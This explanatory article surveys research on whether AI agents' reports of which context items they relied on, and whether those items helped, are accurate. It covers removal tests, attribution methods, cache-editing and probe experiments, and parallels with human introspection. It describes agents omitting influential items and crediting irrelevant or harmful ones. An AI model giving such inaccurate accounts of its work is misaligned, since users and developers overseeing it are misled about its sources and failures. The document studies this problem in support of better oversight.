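# How reliable are AI agents' reports of which information they used and whether it helped?

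## What an agent reports about its information, and what would make the report true

A language model is a program that continues the text it receives, producing one fragment at a time. An AI agent is a language model that can act on a task by using tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Software around the model passes its commands to the tools and returns the results, repeating this until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing. The model's context is all the text it can read at a given step. This includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and, for most agents, a good deal of other material. The agent's answer may draw on any of this text or none of it, because the model also has knowledge from its training.

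A context item is one separable piece of this information, such as a passage that a search system retrieved, the output of a tool, or a lesson from an earlier task. Some agents keep such lessons in a playbook, a list that the agent adds to after tasks and reads in its prompt on later ones. A user's suggestion ("I think it's Lisbon, but I'm not sure") and an answer from another AI system are also context items. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven kinds of item, including metadata attached to a question and claims of expertise.

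A self-report is the agent's own statement of which context items it relied on, or of how useful they were. The most familiar form is the inline citation, a marker after a sentence that points to the passage the sentence supposedly comes from. An agent can instead make one statement about the whole answer. Zhou and colleagues had models end each answer with a line that began "RELIED ON:" and then named the information the answer depended on or said "none". Developers also ask the agent after the task is over ("which of the notes did you use?"). An agent that keeps a playbook may reply with helpfulness tags, as in the playbook system ACE. These are labels such as "helpful" or "harmful" that the model puts on context items after a task and that software can then count.

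These forms differ in what it means to leave an item out. If a sentence has no citation, the agent may simply not have bothered to add one. But an agent that writes "none" denies using any item, and one whose closing line names two items out of five comes close to denying that it used the other three. Such a line contains an omission if it leaves out an item that made a difference, and a false attribution if it credits an item that didn't. Where the agent makes the statement also matters, because many models write out a reasoning trace before they answer. Zhou and colleagues judge the final answer and its closing line, on the ground that the user sees nothing else and so learns nothing from an admission made only in the trace.

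### Support, influence and benefit

An agent that says "I used the search result" can mean at least three things. It may mean that the search result supports the answer by giving evidence for it, which anyone can check by reading the two side by side. It may mean that the search result influenced the answer, so that the agent would have answered differently without it. Reading them can't show this, because it is a fact about the agent's behaviour. Or it may mean that the search result helped. The measured benefit is the agent's success rate with the search result minus its success rate without it, and it can be negative.

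An invented example shows how much these can differ. A company has a coding agent write a function that charges customers for unpaid invoices, and judges whether the function works by running a suite of tests. Three notes in the agent's playbook are relevant to the task.

The cents note records that the database stores amounts in cents. Nothing else in the agent's context shows this, and an agent that assumes the amounts are in whole euros charges every customer 100 times too much. The retry note is advice to resend a payment request if the payment service does not respond in time. This was sound when the agent wrote it, but the company has since changed the service. The service now sometimes completes a payment late, and a second request then charges the customer twice. The missing-record note is a reminder to check that a customer record exists before reading from it, which the agent does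 anyway.

Suppose that the company runs the task many times with all three notes, and many times again with one of them taken out and all else the same (a removal test). The agent succeeds in 60% of the runs with all three notes. The other figures, also invented, might look like this:

| Note | Supports the code | Influences the code | Success without the note | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
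| Cents note | Yes | Yes | 0% | +60 points |
| Retry note | Yes | Yes | 90% | −30 points |
| Missing-record note | Yes | No | 60% | 0 |

Suppose the agent finishes by reporting that it relied on all three notes. As a claim about support, the report is true, because each note gives a reason for some line of the code, and a note can do that even if its advice is no longer good. As a claim about influence, it is wrong about one note, since the agent would have checked for missing records anyway. If the company reads the report as a list of what helped, it is wrong about two of the notes, one of which did damage.

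Information can also influence an agent's output without supporting it. For example, a user might say that the late fee is probably 2%, and the agent might write 2% into the function when it would otherwise have looked up the fee and found 3%. The user's guess provides little or no evidence about the fee, but it determined what the agent wrote.

Information can also help an agent without supporting its answer, though this is less common. A mistaken suggestion may prompt the agent to check a point that it would have skipped, and the check may lead it to the right answer. The suggestion was influential if influence means any change in the answer. Zhou and colleagues count an item as influential only if the model gives the answer that the item points to and rarely gives that answer otherwise, so they would not count a suggestion that merely provoked a correction. Readers who compare findings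 on self-reports need to know which definition the researchers used.

Information can benefit an agent across many runs without influencing every run. An item that never changes anything the agent does cannot raise its success rate. But if a note raises the rate from 60% to 90%, it may not have mattered in a particular run, because most runs would have succeeded without it. A tag that an agent attaches to a note after one task could therefore mean either that the note is useful in general or that it made the difference in that task.

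Whether an item helps also depends on the model that uses it. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that retrieve passages and give them to a language model to answer questions. The study counted a passage as useful to a model only if that model answered more accurately with it than without any passage. It tested four models on six question sets, and each model did best with the passages that had proved useful to that same model. Passages that human annotators had marked as the right evidence were often second best, which makes them a strong general choice. According to Zhang and colleagues, a relevant and correct passage may not help because the model already knows the answer or because it cannot interpret and apply what the passage contains. The missing-record note is an example of the first problem, but a weaker coding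 agent that forgets such checks might need the note badly.

Zhang and colleagues add that a passage can be useful for more than improving accuracy. Even when a model can answer correctly by itself, a cited source gives the reader something to verify. This is a good reason to cite sources that support an answer, but it does not help a reader who takes a citation to mean that the answer came from that source. An agent that cites every relevant item it sees can do very well on support while revealing nothing about which items influenced its answer.

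### Who relies on these reports

Much of a report's value to users lies in telling them whether an answer is independent of what they said. Suppose a tenant mentions in her question that she thinks her notice period is two months, and the model answers "two months". If the model would have said so anyway, she has a second opinion. If it said so only because she suggested it, she has her own opinion back, and she can't tell which from the answer alone. A report that wrongly omits her suggestion leads her to count one opinion twice, while one that wrongly cites it leads her to discard a real confirmation. Zhou and colleagues warn that a user may take "RELIED ON: none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge, and they advise that in high-stakes settings such statements should complement re-running the model without the information, not replace it. They did not test whether users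 act on the statements, so how much harm a wrong one does in practice is an open question.

Developers read self-reports to find out why an agent failed. In the invented example, a developer who investigates the double charges and sees that the agent credited only the cents note will probably search the code or blame the model, and leave the outdated retry note in place. A false attribution also wastes effort, because the developer rewrites a harmless note and the failure comes back.

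A wrong closing line misleads one reader about one answer, but in a memory system, the software that decides which lessons an agent keeps, a wrong helpfulness tag stays on file. If the agent tags the retry note as helpful, the system will include it in every later payment task, perhaps with a growing count of favourable tags. If the agent fails to credit the cents note, the system may delete the one lesson the agent cannot do without. Keeping the missing-record note does less harm, since it only takes up some space in the prompt and some of the model's attention. To decide which notes to keep, the company needs to know whether each one helped. The agent did follow the retry note, but a truthful report of that would not show whether the note helped.

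### The human precedent

Psychologists had already found the same problem in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed the evidence on whether people can report what influenced their judgments and choices, and added some small experiments. In one study they reviewed, Norman Maier (1931) asked participants to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both. The difficult solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When participants were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a cue he had shown to be useless. All of these participants credited the useless cue and denied that the swinging cord had played any part, so their reports contained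 both a false attribution and an omission.

Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments gave similar results. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all of the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that their mother used the brand or that they liked the box. Shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and virtually all denied that position had affected their choice.

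Another experiment comes close to a removal test. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a novel, and some copies left out a passage about a baby's messy crib. The deletion had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the extract's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked what caused their response judge which causes would be plausible, rather than remembering how the response came about. The main evidence is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported, including the mistaken ones. On this account, people will be right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, which is often, but they will be right for the same reason an onlooker would be.

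The psychologist Daryl Bem had already made a similar argument in his self-perception theory, which he set out at length in 1972. He proposed that people infer their own attitudes and motives partly from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it, much as an observer would. In an experiment he published with McConnell in 1970, students wrote an essay against their own opinion, believing they had chosen to do so. They shifted towards the view they had defended, and then reported that they had held it a week earlier. Zhou and colleagues cite Bem as a parallel because they think language models must also infer what an answer depended on.

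Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. Some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish, and others may have been right that something else mattered more. They had also picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about which influences would have an effect were no better than the participants'.

Later critics have gone further. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, and then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights were compared with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were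 paid for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than the person did. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that people know no more about their choices than an onlooker does. But it doesn't show that the stocking shoppers' reports were accurate. The attributes in Morris and colleagues' task were in plain view, and each was an obvious reason to prefer one home to another. Nisbett and Wilson also expected accurate reports under those conditions.

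## Measuring use and benefit by removing information

A removal test needs several runs and a rule for interpreting them, because an agent's answer to the same question can vary. A language model normally picks each fragment of text partly at random. If an agent says "Lisbon" with a user's suggestion and "Porto" without it, the suggestion may have changed the answer, or the agent may have been giving sometimes one answer and sometimes the other regardless of the suggestion.

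### From repeated answers to a verdict

Zhou and colleagues' rule applies to items that point to a particular answer, such as the suggestion "I think it's Lisbon". They first record the agent's answer with the item present. Then they remove only the item from the prompt and sample four new answers. A second language model judges which of the answers match the answer the item points to in meaning, so "Lisbon" and "It's Lisbon, in Portugal" count as the same.

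- The item is influential if the agent originally gave the item's answer and at most one of the four new answers matches it.
- The item is non-influential if at least three of the four match, or if the agent did not give the item's answer in the first place.
- Otherwise the item is unscored, and the researchers leave it out of the evaluation. This happened to between 1% and 6% of user suggestions, depending on the model and the question set.

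Four answers are a small sample. Suppose an agent would say "Lisbon" half of the time without any suggestion. Then at most one of the four answers would match in 31% of tests, and three or more would match in another 31%, so the verdict depends on luck. But if the agent would say "Lisbon" only one time in ten, the verdict would be "influential" in 95% of tests.

Most of the cases that Zhou and colleagues studied were clear-cut. When they sampled more answers to some of the questions, influential suggestions raised the share of answers that adopted them by more than 80 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 9 points for non-influential ones. They also simulated four fresh answers for every item, and 97–98% of the verdicts stayed the same. A report that agreed perfectly with the original verdicts would score 0.95 to 0.97 in balanced accuracy against the simulated ones, which is roughly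 the highest meaningful score on this test.

The judge can also make mistakes. Annotators examined 100 cases in which a model's self-report disagreed with the verdict and questioned the verdict in eight. In one of these, a user had suggested "raindrops", and the model had answered "rain" three times without the suggestion. The judge did not accept "rain" as a match, so it counted the suggestion as influential. The error rate over all verdicts is probably lower, because the annotators looked only at disagreements.

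A more basic limitation is that the rule captures what an agent usually does, which may differ from what it did in a particular run. In another of the 100 cases, a model did not recognise a phrase in the question and wrote in its reasoning that it would go with the search result. But it gave the same answer in three of four runs without the search result. The rule therefore classes the search result as non-influential and the model's report of relying on it as a false attribution, although the report may well have been true of the original run.

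### Scoring a self-report

Once the researcher has determined whether each item was influential, they can score the agent's reports. The omission rate is the share of influential items that the agent leaves out. The false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential items that the agent says it used. Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of these two rates.

Suppose an agent answers 200 questions, each with one suggestion from the user, and 40 of the suggestions are influential. The agent credits 10 of these 40 and 16 of the other 160.

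- Omission rate: 30 / 40 = 75%
- False-attribution rate: 16 / 160 = 10%
- Balanced accuracy: 1 − (0.75 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.575

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The agent is right about 154 of the 200 suggestions, or 77%. An agent that wrote "none" every time would be right about 160, or 80%, even though its reports would contain no information. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as for an agent that credited every suggestion or decided by tossing a coin.

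Balanced accuracy does not depend on how common influential items are, which makes it suitable for comparing models. But a user who reads a single report also needs to know how common they are to judge whether the report is likely to be correct. In the example, 10 of the 26 suggestions that the agent credited were influential (38%), and 144 of its 174 "none" statements were correct (83%). If half of the suggestions had been influential and the agent's error rates had stayed the same, 71% of its credits and 55% of its "none" statements would have been correct.

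### Whether the information helped

Let u stand for an item's measured benefit and Acc for the agent's success rate. Then

u = Acc(with the item) − Acc(without the item)

A researcher can measure influence by comparing the agent's answers with each other, without knowing which are right, but measuring benefit requires knowing whether each run succeeded. A language model's judgment of success may not be good enough. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of playbook lessons on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. When they replaced the benchmark's own check with a model's judgment of whether the agent had reached its goal, the lessons they selected did not help in either of the two settings they report.

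Researchers can measure an item's benefit even when the influence rule does not apply to it. For example, the lesson "check the currency before you compare prices" points to no particular answer, so the four new answers have nothing to match. A researcher can still compare success rates with and without the lesson.

Measuring benefit also takes far more runs than measuring use. If a suggestion determines the agent's answer, removing it changes how often the agent gives that answer by about 80 percentage points, and four runs are usually enough to notice. A lesson that raises success from 60% to 63% may be well worth keeping, but even forty runs are too few to detect that difference.

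### Two notes that do the same job

Removing one item at a time can badly underestimate the benefit of items that overlap. Suppose a playbook contains two notes that both say the database stores amounts in cents. The agent succeeds in 90% of runs if it has either note or both, and in 30% if it has neither. Removing either note alone doesn't change the success rate, because the other is still there, so each note gets a measured benefit of 0. If a company deleted both notes because of these results, the agent's success rate would fall to 30%.

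The influence rule has the same weakness. If two retrieved passages give the same answer, and the agent would not have known it otherwise, removing just one leaves the answer unchanged. Both passages therefore count as non-influential, and a report that the agent used either one counts as a false attribution.

One remedy is to average an item's effect over whether the other items are present. The first cents note adds 0.6 to the success rate when the second is absent and 0 when it is present, so its average effect is 0.3. The second note also gets 0.3. This average is the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in 1965 in an article on weighted voting. For an item j among many,

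θⱼ = E[V(T ∪ {j}) − V(T)]

where V(T) is the success rate when the agent has the set of items T, and the average E runs over all possible sets of the other items, each equally likely.

The Banzhaf value shows that the notes matter, but it doesn't show that one of them is redundant. Suppose instead that the agent succeeded in 90% of runs with both notes and in 30% with only one or none. Each note would again have a Banzhaf value of 0.3, but deleting either would now lose the whole gain, so removing one at a time would give each a value of 0.6. A set of items chosen by their individual values therefore still needs to be tested as a whole.

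Pham and colleagues found an example of this in a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The agent succeeded in 75.9% of tasks when given every group of lessons with a positive estimated value, and in 83.1% when given only the best of these lessons, up to 40% of the playbook's length. They conclude that the small positive effects did not add up when the agent had all the groups at once.

### Leaving items out at random

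A researcher can test all four combinations of including or leaving out two notes, but 20 notes have more than a million combinations. Random inclusion avoids the need to test them all by giving each note an independent 50% chance of being included in each run. A note's estimated effect is the average result of the runs that included it minus the average result of those that did not.

For the two cents notes, runs with the first note succeed 90% of the time. Runs without it succeed 60% of the time on average, because half of them have the second note and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half have neither note and succeed 30% of the time. The difference, 0.3, is the first note's Banzhaf value. This comparison works however the items interact, because the coin tosses make every other item equally common in runs with and without the item being measured. Each run also contributes to the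 estimate for every item.

ContextCite, a method from 2024, uses random removal to explain a single answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, set out how this kind of method works. The researcher divides the context into sources, such as sentences, and records the answer that the model gives with all of them. The next step is to remove a random selection of the sources and compute how probable that same answer has become. The model does not have to write anything new for this, because it can assign a probability to any text it receives. After at least 32 such removals, the researcher fits a linear formula:

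predicted score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was present and 0 if not, and the score is the answer's probability converted to a scale without upper or lower limits. The weight wᵢ is the estimated influence of source i. A linear formula can't represent redundancy or other interactions between sources, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that such formulas often predict the effects of removing sources well.

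ContextCite's weights differ slightly from the verdicts of Zhou and colleagues because the weights measure each source's effect on the probability of the model's exact wording. A source can therefore get a high weight because the model would have phrased the same answer differently without it. The weights also don't measure whether the answer was right, so a passage that the answer depended on gets a high weight even if it led the model into an error.

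Pham and colleagues apply the same design to task success. They sort the lessons of a playbook into eight groups by meaning, include each group with probability ½ in every practice run, and record whether the run succeeded. A regression then estimates the effects of all eight groups together, with a separate baseline for each task so that differences in task difficulty do not distort the comparison.

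The precision of such an estimate depends on the number of runs. About half of n runs include a given group, and the rest do not. If results vary between runs of the same task with variance σ², the average of each half has a variance of about σ²/(n/2), and the difference between the two averages has a variance of about 4σ²/n. For a task that the agent either passes or fails, σ² is at most 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. At that maximum, 400 runs give an estimate with a variance of about 4 × 0.25 / 400 = 0.0025. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of the variance, which is 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

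A lesson with a true effect of +3 points could therefore easily appear to have an effect of −5 or +10. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 10,000 runs, so Pham and colleagues measure groups of lessons, which can have much larger effects. In four settings where a playbook had reduced success, they identified nine clearly harmful groups, with effects between −4 and −32 points. The agents' own helpfulness tags had often failed to flag these groups. But a group's result does not show which lesson was responsible, so a good lesson may be deleted along with harmful ones.

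The researchers calculate that removing one group at a time would have required 4.5 times as many runs for the same precision. They would have had to divide the runs among nine conditions, one with the full playbook and eight with a group missing.

### Estimating influence from attention

Dozens of extra computations per answer are practical in a study but a burden for a service that gives thousands of answers a day. The model's attention weights are a source of evidence that requires less computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which calculate how strongly to draw on every earlier fragment of text as they produce each new one. They do this many times in parallel, in components called attention heads. Because the model already calculates these weights while writing the answer, using them takes almost no extra computation.

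One way to estimate each passage's influence is to average its weights over all heads, but in earlier tests this worked for some models and not for others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it quite inaccurate for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft. When that model answered a question about the length of a field goal in an American football game, averaging gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary part of the match report. Some heads concentrated on the relevant distances, but others attended to unrelated text.

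Their own method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each attention head. They took 2,000 example answers, made 32 random removals for each, and adjusted a coefficient for every head until the weighted attention predicted the effects of the removals. Training takes about as much computation as running the model over a text 64,000 times. Attributing a new answer then takes less than half as long as a single run.

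On three models of modest size, AT2 predicted the effects of removing information about as well as formulas fitted separately to each answer from many removals, even when its training examples came from a general collection of instructions rather than from the task being tested. This is good evidence that attention can substitute for removal tests, at least for models like these. But AT2 requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer their models only as an online service don't usually provide.

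The researchers also used AT2 to improve answers to questions that came with several passages, only two of which were relevant. When they deleted the lowest-scoring passages and had the model answer again, its answers improved. The deleted passages had evidently made the first answers worse, so a low influence score does not guarantee that an item is harmless.

### Agents that act over many steps

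In a long agent run, it is difficult to remove one piece of information and keep everything else the same, and it's not always clear what that would mean. If a researcher removes the output of an early search, the agent may open a different file next, run into a different error and end with a different result. Even two runs with identical information can diverge this way, because the model's choices are partly random.

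The researcher could let the runs diverge and compare how they end. This captures everything the item led to, but it takes many complete runs. Alternatively, the researcher could keep the recorded run fixed, delete the item from the record, and recompute the probability of the agent's next action. This takes much less computation, but it captures only what the item contributed directly at that step.

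The difference can be large. Suppose the coding agent in the invoice example reads the retry note, writes a plan that includes "resend the request if there is no reply", and then writes its code from the plan. If the researcher deletes the note from the record but leaves the plan, the code remains almost as probable as before. The note then seems to have had no influence, even though the agent might never have planned to resend anything without the note.

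Some items can't be removed cleanly. Zhou and colleagues point out that a user's suggestion is easy to remove, but a system prompt, a mid-run tool output, or the earlier conversation is not. If the record shows a tool call with no output, the agent may respond to the gap, perhaps by calling the tool again. The researcher can insert an error message or a neutral result instead, but the test then compares two different pieces of information. And if the system prompt defines the task, removing it changes the task. Playbook lessons are much easier to remove because each is a separate line in a list.

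#### Following information back through a conversation

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) addresses effects that pass through several turns. In one example, an airline's customer-service agent tells a customer that her travel insurance will provide a full refund. The agent relied on its earlier finding that she was eligible, which it had based on a health reason she gave and an insurance entry in her booking. It had found the booking through the user ID she gave at the start. A method applied once to the whole conversation gives its highest score to the message just before the agent's claim. That message confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance.

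Tokengeist instead traces the claim back in stages. It applies an ordinary attribution method, such as AT2, to the claim and selects up to three earlier turns. If a selected turn is the agent's own message, Tokengeist applies the method again to that message. If the turn is a tool output, Tokengeist moves to the message in which the agent called the tool and continues from there. It stops when it reaches input from the user or the system prompt.

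The test covered 3,970 statements from 685 conversations. With four open models doing the attribution, single-pass methods found 11–38% of the original sources and Tokengeist found 82–94%. Returning more turns naturally finds more of the right ones, but a combined measure that also penalises wrong links still improved by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest attention-based methods.

The correct answers in this benchmark are maps of where the information in each statement came from. Language models made these maps, and people checked a sample and settled some disagreements. The maps do not show what would have happened without a given turn. If an agent already knew a fact and a tool output repeated it, the map would trace the fact to the tool output, even though removing that output might have changed nothing. Tokengeist is therefore better evidence of which messages support a statement,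 directly or through other messages, than of which messages influenced it.

#### Scoring each step of a run

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, look for the step that led an agent to a particular action. They show the model the recorded run one step at a time and compute the probability of the final action after each step. A step's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability when the step is added. Within the highest-scoring steps, they then score each sentence by how much the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed and by how probable the action is given that sentence alone.

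In one case, a financial assistant instructed to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest score went to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had paid for itself.

Because this method adds steps in order, the credit a note gets depends on its position. If two notes contain overlapping information, the first gets nearly all the credit. If the notes work only in combination, the second gets the credit.

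There is little evidence that the method is accurate. Qian and colleagues tested it on eight runs they constructed themselves. Five annotators marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to the action, and the researchers kept the sentences that all five had marked. The method's top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both ContextCite and removing one sentence at a time. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. The annotators were also judging which causes looked plausible, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments show that such judgments can be far from the real causes.

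### Comparing cost and accuracy

The methods differ by several orders of magnitude in how much compute they need. In the table below, a "pass" means running the model once over existing text to calculate probabilities, which takes much less compute than having it write a new answer.

| Method | What it estimates | Extra computation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers without the item (Zhou and colleagues) | Whether the answer changes | 4 new answers per item | Ability to ask again |
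| Linear formula for one answer (ContextCite) | Effect on the probability of the answer | At least 32 passes per answer | Probabilities from the model |
| Learned attention (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | The same effect, predicted | Less than half a pass per answer, after about 64,000 for training | Internal access to the model |
| Backward tracing (Tang and colleagues) | Where the content came from | One attribution per message traced | A transcript and an open model to read it |
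| Step-by-step scoring (Qian and colleagues) | Which step made the action probable | 1 pass per step, then 2 per sentence in selected steps | Probabilities from the model |
| Random inclusion (Pham and colleagues) | Effect on task success | 600–684 complete runs for eight groups of lessons | Tasks with a known outcome |

These methods can't all be ranked by accuracy, because the researchers checked them against different things. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared predictions with the effects of actually removing information, which is the most direct check of influence. Tang and colleagues used maps of where information came from, and Qian and colleagues used human opinion. Pham and colleagues checked whether agents did better with the lessons their estimates favoured.

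For a short question with one removable item, the most direct test takes fairly little compute. Zhou and colleagues found that a single new answer without the item reproduced their four-answer verdicts with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though this figure is somewhat optimistic because the single answer was one of the four. The compute needed rises with the number of items. Their full test needs eight new answers for two items, and more to find items that matter only in combination.

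Of the methods in the table, only random inclusion measures benefit.

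## How a model arrives at its account of its sources

Suppose a user gives a model a document that says "The capital of France is Paris", asks for the capital of France, and gets the answer "Paris". If she then asks where the answer came from, the model could arrive at its reply in at least three ways:

- It could re-read the document, find the answer there, and credit the document.
- It could judge the answer against its own knowledge, find that it knew this already, and credit its knowledge.
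- It could read a trace, meaning some internal record that the earlier computation left behind.

By re-reading a document, a model can check whether it supports the answer, but the model would give the same reply whether or not the document had influenced that answer. Comparing the answer with its own knowledge shows what the model could have said without the document, which may differ from how it got the answer this time. Only a trace could contain information about what happened while the model was answering.

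### The key-value cache

A transformer keeps the results of much of its earlier work in a key-value cache. At each layer, or stage of its computation, it computes and stores two lists of numbers for each fragment of text, a key and a value. When it processes a later fragment, the keys help determine how strongly it draws on each earlier fragment, and the values supply the information.

The cache holds more than the words themselves, because each entry depends on all the text before it. The question "What is the capital of France?" produces different keys and values after a document about France than after a sentence about snow. Researchers can therefore edit the cache to change what remains of the earlier computation without changing the conversation's text.

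### Editing the cache before asking about the source

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, used such edits to test all three explanations. They took four open models from the OLMo and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and a pool of 155 simple facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and the like. Each conversation began with a one-sentence document. The instructions told the model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. After the answer, the researchers asked for its source, which the model had to give as "context" or "knowledge". The expected results were:

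| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The researchers made their edits after the model answered and before they asked about the answer's source. When a model had read the Tokyo document and answered "Tokyo", they either deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant fact. None of the four models changed its report, although they could quote the replacement document when asked. Similarly, a model that had answered "Paris" from memory still reported "knowledge" after the researchers inserted a document that gave Paris as the capital. Re-reading alone therefore can't explain the reports.

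Next, the researchers paired runs that had the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the model's cache for the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the second run's document in place. Every report switched to match the run that the cache came from, in both directions and in all four models. Copying the cache from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. The answer and the model's knowledge stayed the same throughout, so judging the answer against that knowledge can't fully explain the reports either. The reports depended on something the model had computed while it read the question and wrote the answer.

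The pattern was nearly as strong with Wikipedia paragraphs. Transplants switched 97–100% of those reports, and at least 98% stayed the same after an edit to the document.

To find out which part of the cache mattered, Afendulev and colleagues compared the average cached values after supporting documents with those after irrelevant ones. At each layer, the difference gives a direction that can be added to the cached values or subtracted from them. In the two smaller models, shifting the cached values by three times this difference reversed 98.9–100% of reports for all four kinds of document. Random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Directions derived from some kinds of fact, such as capitals and chemical symbols, also reversed reports about others, such as painters and inventors.

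These directions, together with similar ones for the keys, account for nearly all of the transplant's effect. When the researchers transplanted the rest of the cache but kept the receiving run's original component along these directions, the share of reports that switched fell from 100% to 1.1% in one model and to zero in the other. When they transplanted only the component along these directions, 97.9% of reports switched in the first model and 100% in the second.

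### What the trace may record

These percentages do not measure how accurate source reports are, because the researchers kept only runs that had produced the expected answer and the expected report. They did this so that they could attribute any change to their edits. In most conditions they kept at least 92% of runs, but the selection still removed cases where a model's report was wrong without any edit. The facts were also short, and the source question always had the same wording.

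A more serious problem is that the trace may record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The researchers chose facts that each model could recall without help, so a removal test would normally class the Paris document as having no influence. The test would then count the expected report, "context", as a false attribution.

Some results suggest that the trace forms early. Among pairs with identical answers, transplanting only the cached question switched 75–100% of reports in three of the four models, while transplanting only the cached answer switched 0–3%. In those three models, much of the trace must have existed before the model wrote the first word of its answer. The trace could be a record that the document matches the question, or a decision about which source to use.

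Some evidence suggests that the trace is connected with use. When Afendulev and colleagues applied the same directions while the two smaller models were still answering, between 51% and 85% of answers switched from the document's value to the remembered one or the other way round, even though the instructions favoured the source they switched away from. But a signal that a relevant document is present might have the same effect, since a model that detects none would naturally answer from memory.

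The researchers also tried to isolate the model's use of a document by comparing runs with the same false document but different instructions about whether to trust it. Subtracting the resulting direction from the cached answer removed 72% of the "context" reports about false documents in one model and 100% in the other. Adding it almost never produced a "context" report in the second model. They conclude that neither comparison gives a pure signal of use.

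### Detecting the source with a probe

If a model contains information about its sources, an outside program such as a probe may be able to read it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. They tested which names in Wikipedia passages a model could recall without the passage. They then deleted the names it knew, so that it had to remember them, and left in the names it didn't know, so that it had to read them. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

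The best probes scored up to 0.96 on macro-F1, which weights both classes equally and has a maximum of 1. Some of that success came from the wording of the passages, since classifiers given only the text, without activations, scored 0.65–0.67. The probes also relied partly on whether the answer appeared in the prompt. When the researchers put the answer in an unrelated passage, so that the model had to answer from memory, the more robust probe scored only 0.724 and a more complex one scored 0.541, close to chance.

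This method also has difficulty distinguishing a source the model used from one that was merely available, because each training example had only one source available. The most relevant test uses prompts that contradict what the model remembers, so the answer shows which source it used. The probe scored 0.77–0.81 on that test. So activations do contain information about which source a model used, but the probe recovers it much less reliably in this test than in the headline result.

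Even if a probe can read information perfectly from a model's activations, the model's own report may not draw on that information. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence that was. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing. By the end of that training, the model got 89.6% right, but only 37.7% when the researchers introduced the disturbance at a later layer. The disturbance was artificial, so these figures don't carry over to source reports, but they show how often a model can fail to report information that its activations contain.

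### How one model decides to cite

Inline citations may arise differently, because the model must decide whether to cite while it is still writing. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied this decision in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and gave it either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied individual activations from one run to the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

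The model's decision whether to cite the document depended heavily on matching names. If "Uganda" appeared in the document, an early layer changed how the model represented the same word in the question. Copying that one representation between runs was enough to restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was identical in both. Later components combined this signal with others. The model's representation of the answer was not among the most decisive influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it.

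Van Dort and Heuss also amplified the components they had identified. A 20% increase restored more than 90% of missing citations, with negligible effect on whether the answers were correct. This suggests that whether the model cites a source is partly separate from how it produces the answer. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, and it may use the same matching of names to find the fact in the document. They studied only one small model.

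In both this study and the source-trace experiments, how the model processed the question after reading the document strongly affected its report. A match between the document and the question may be a good sign that the model will use the document, but anyone can see that match by reading both.

### The dispute over privileged access

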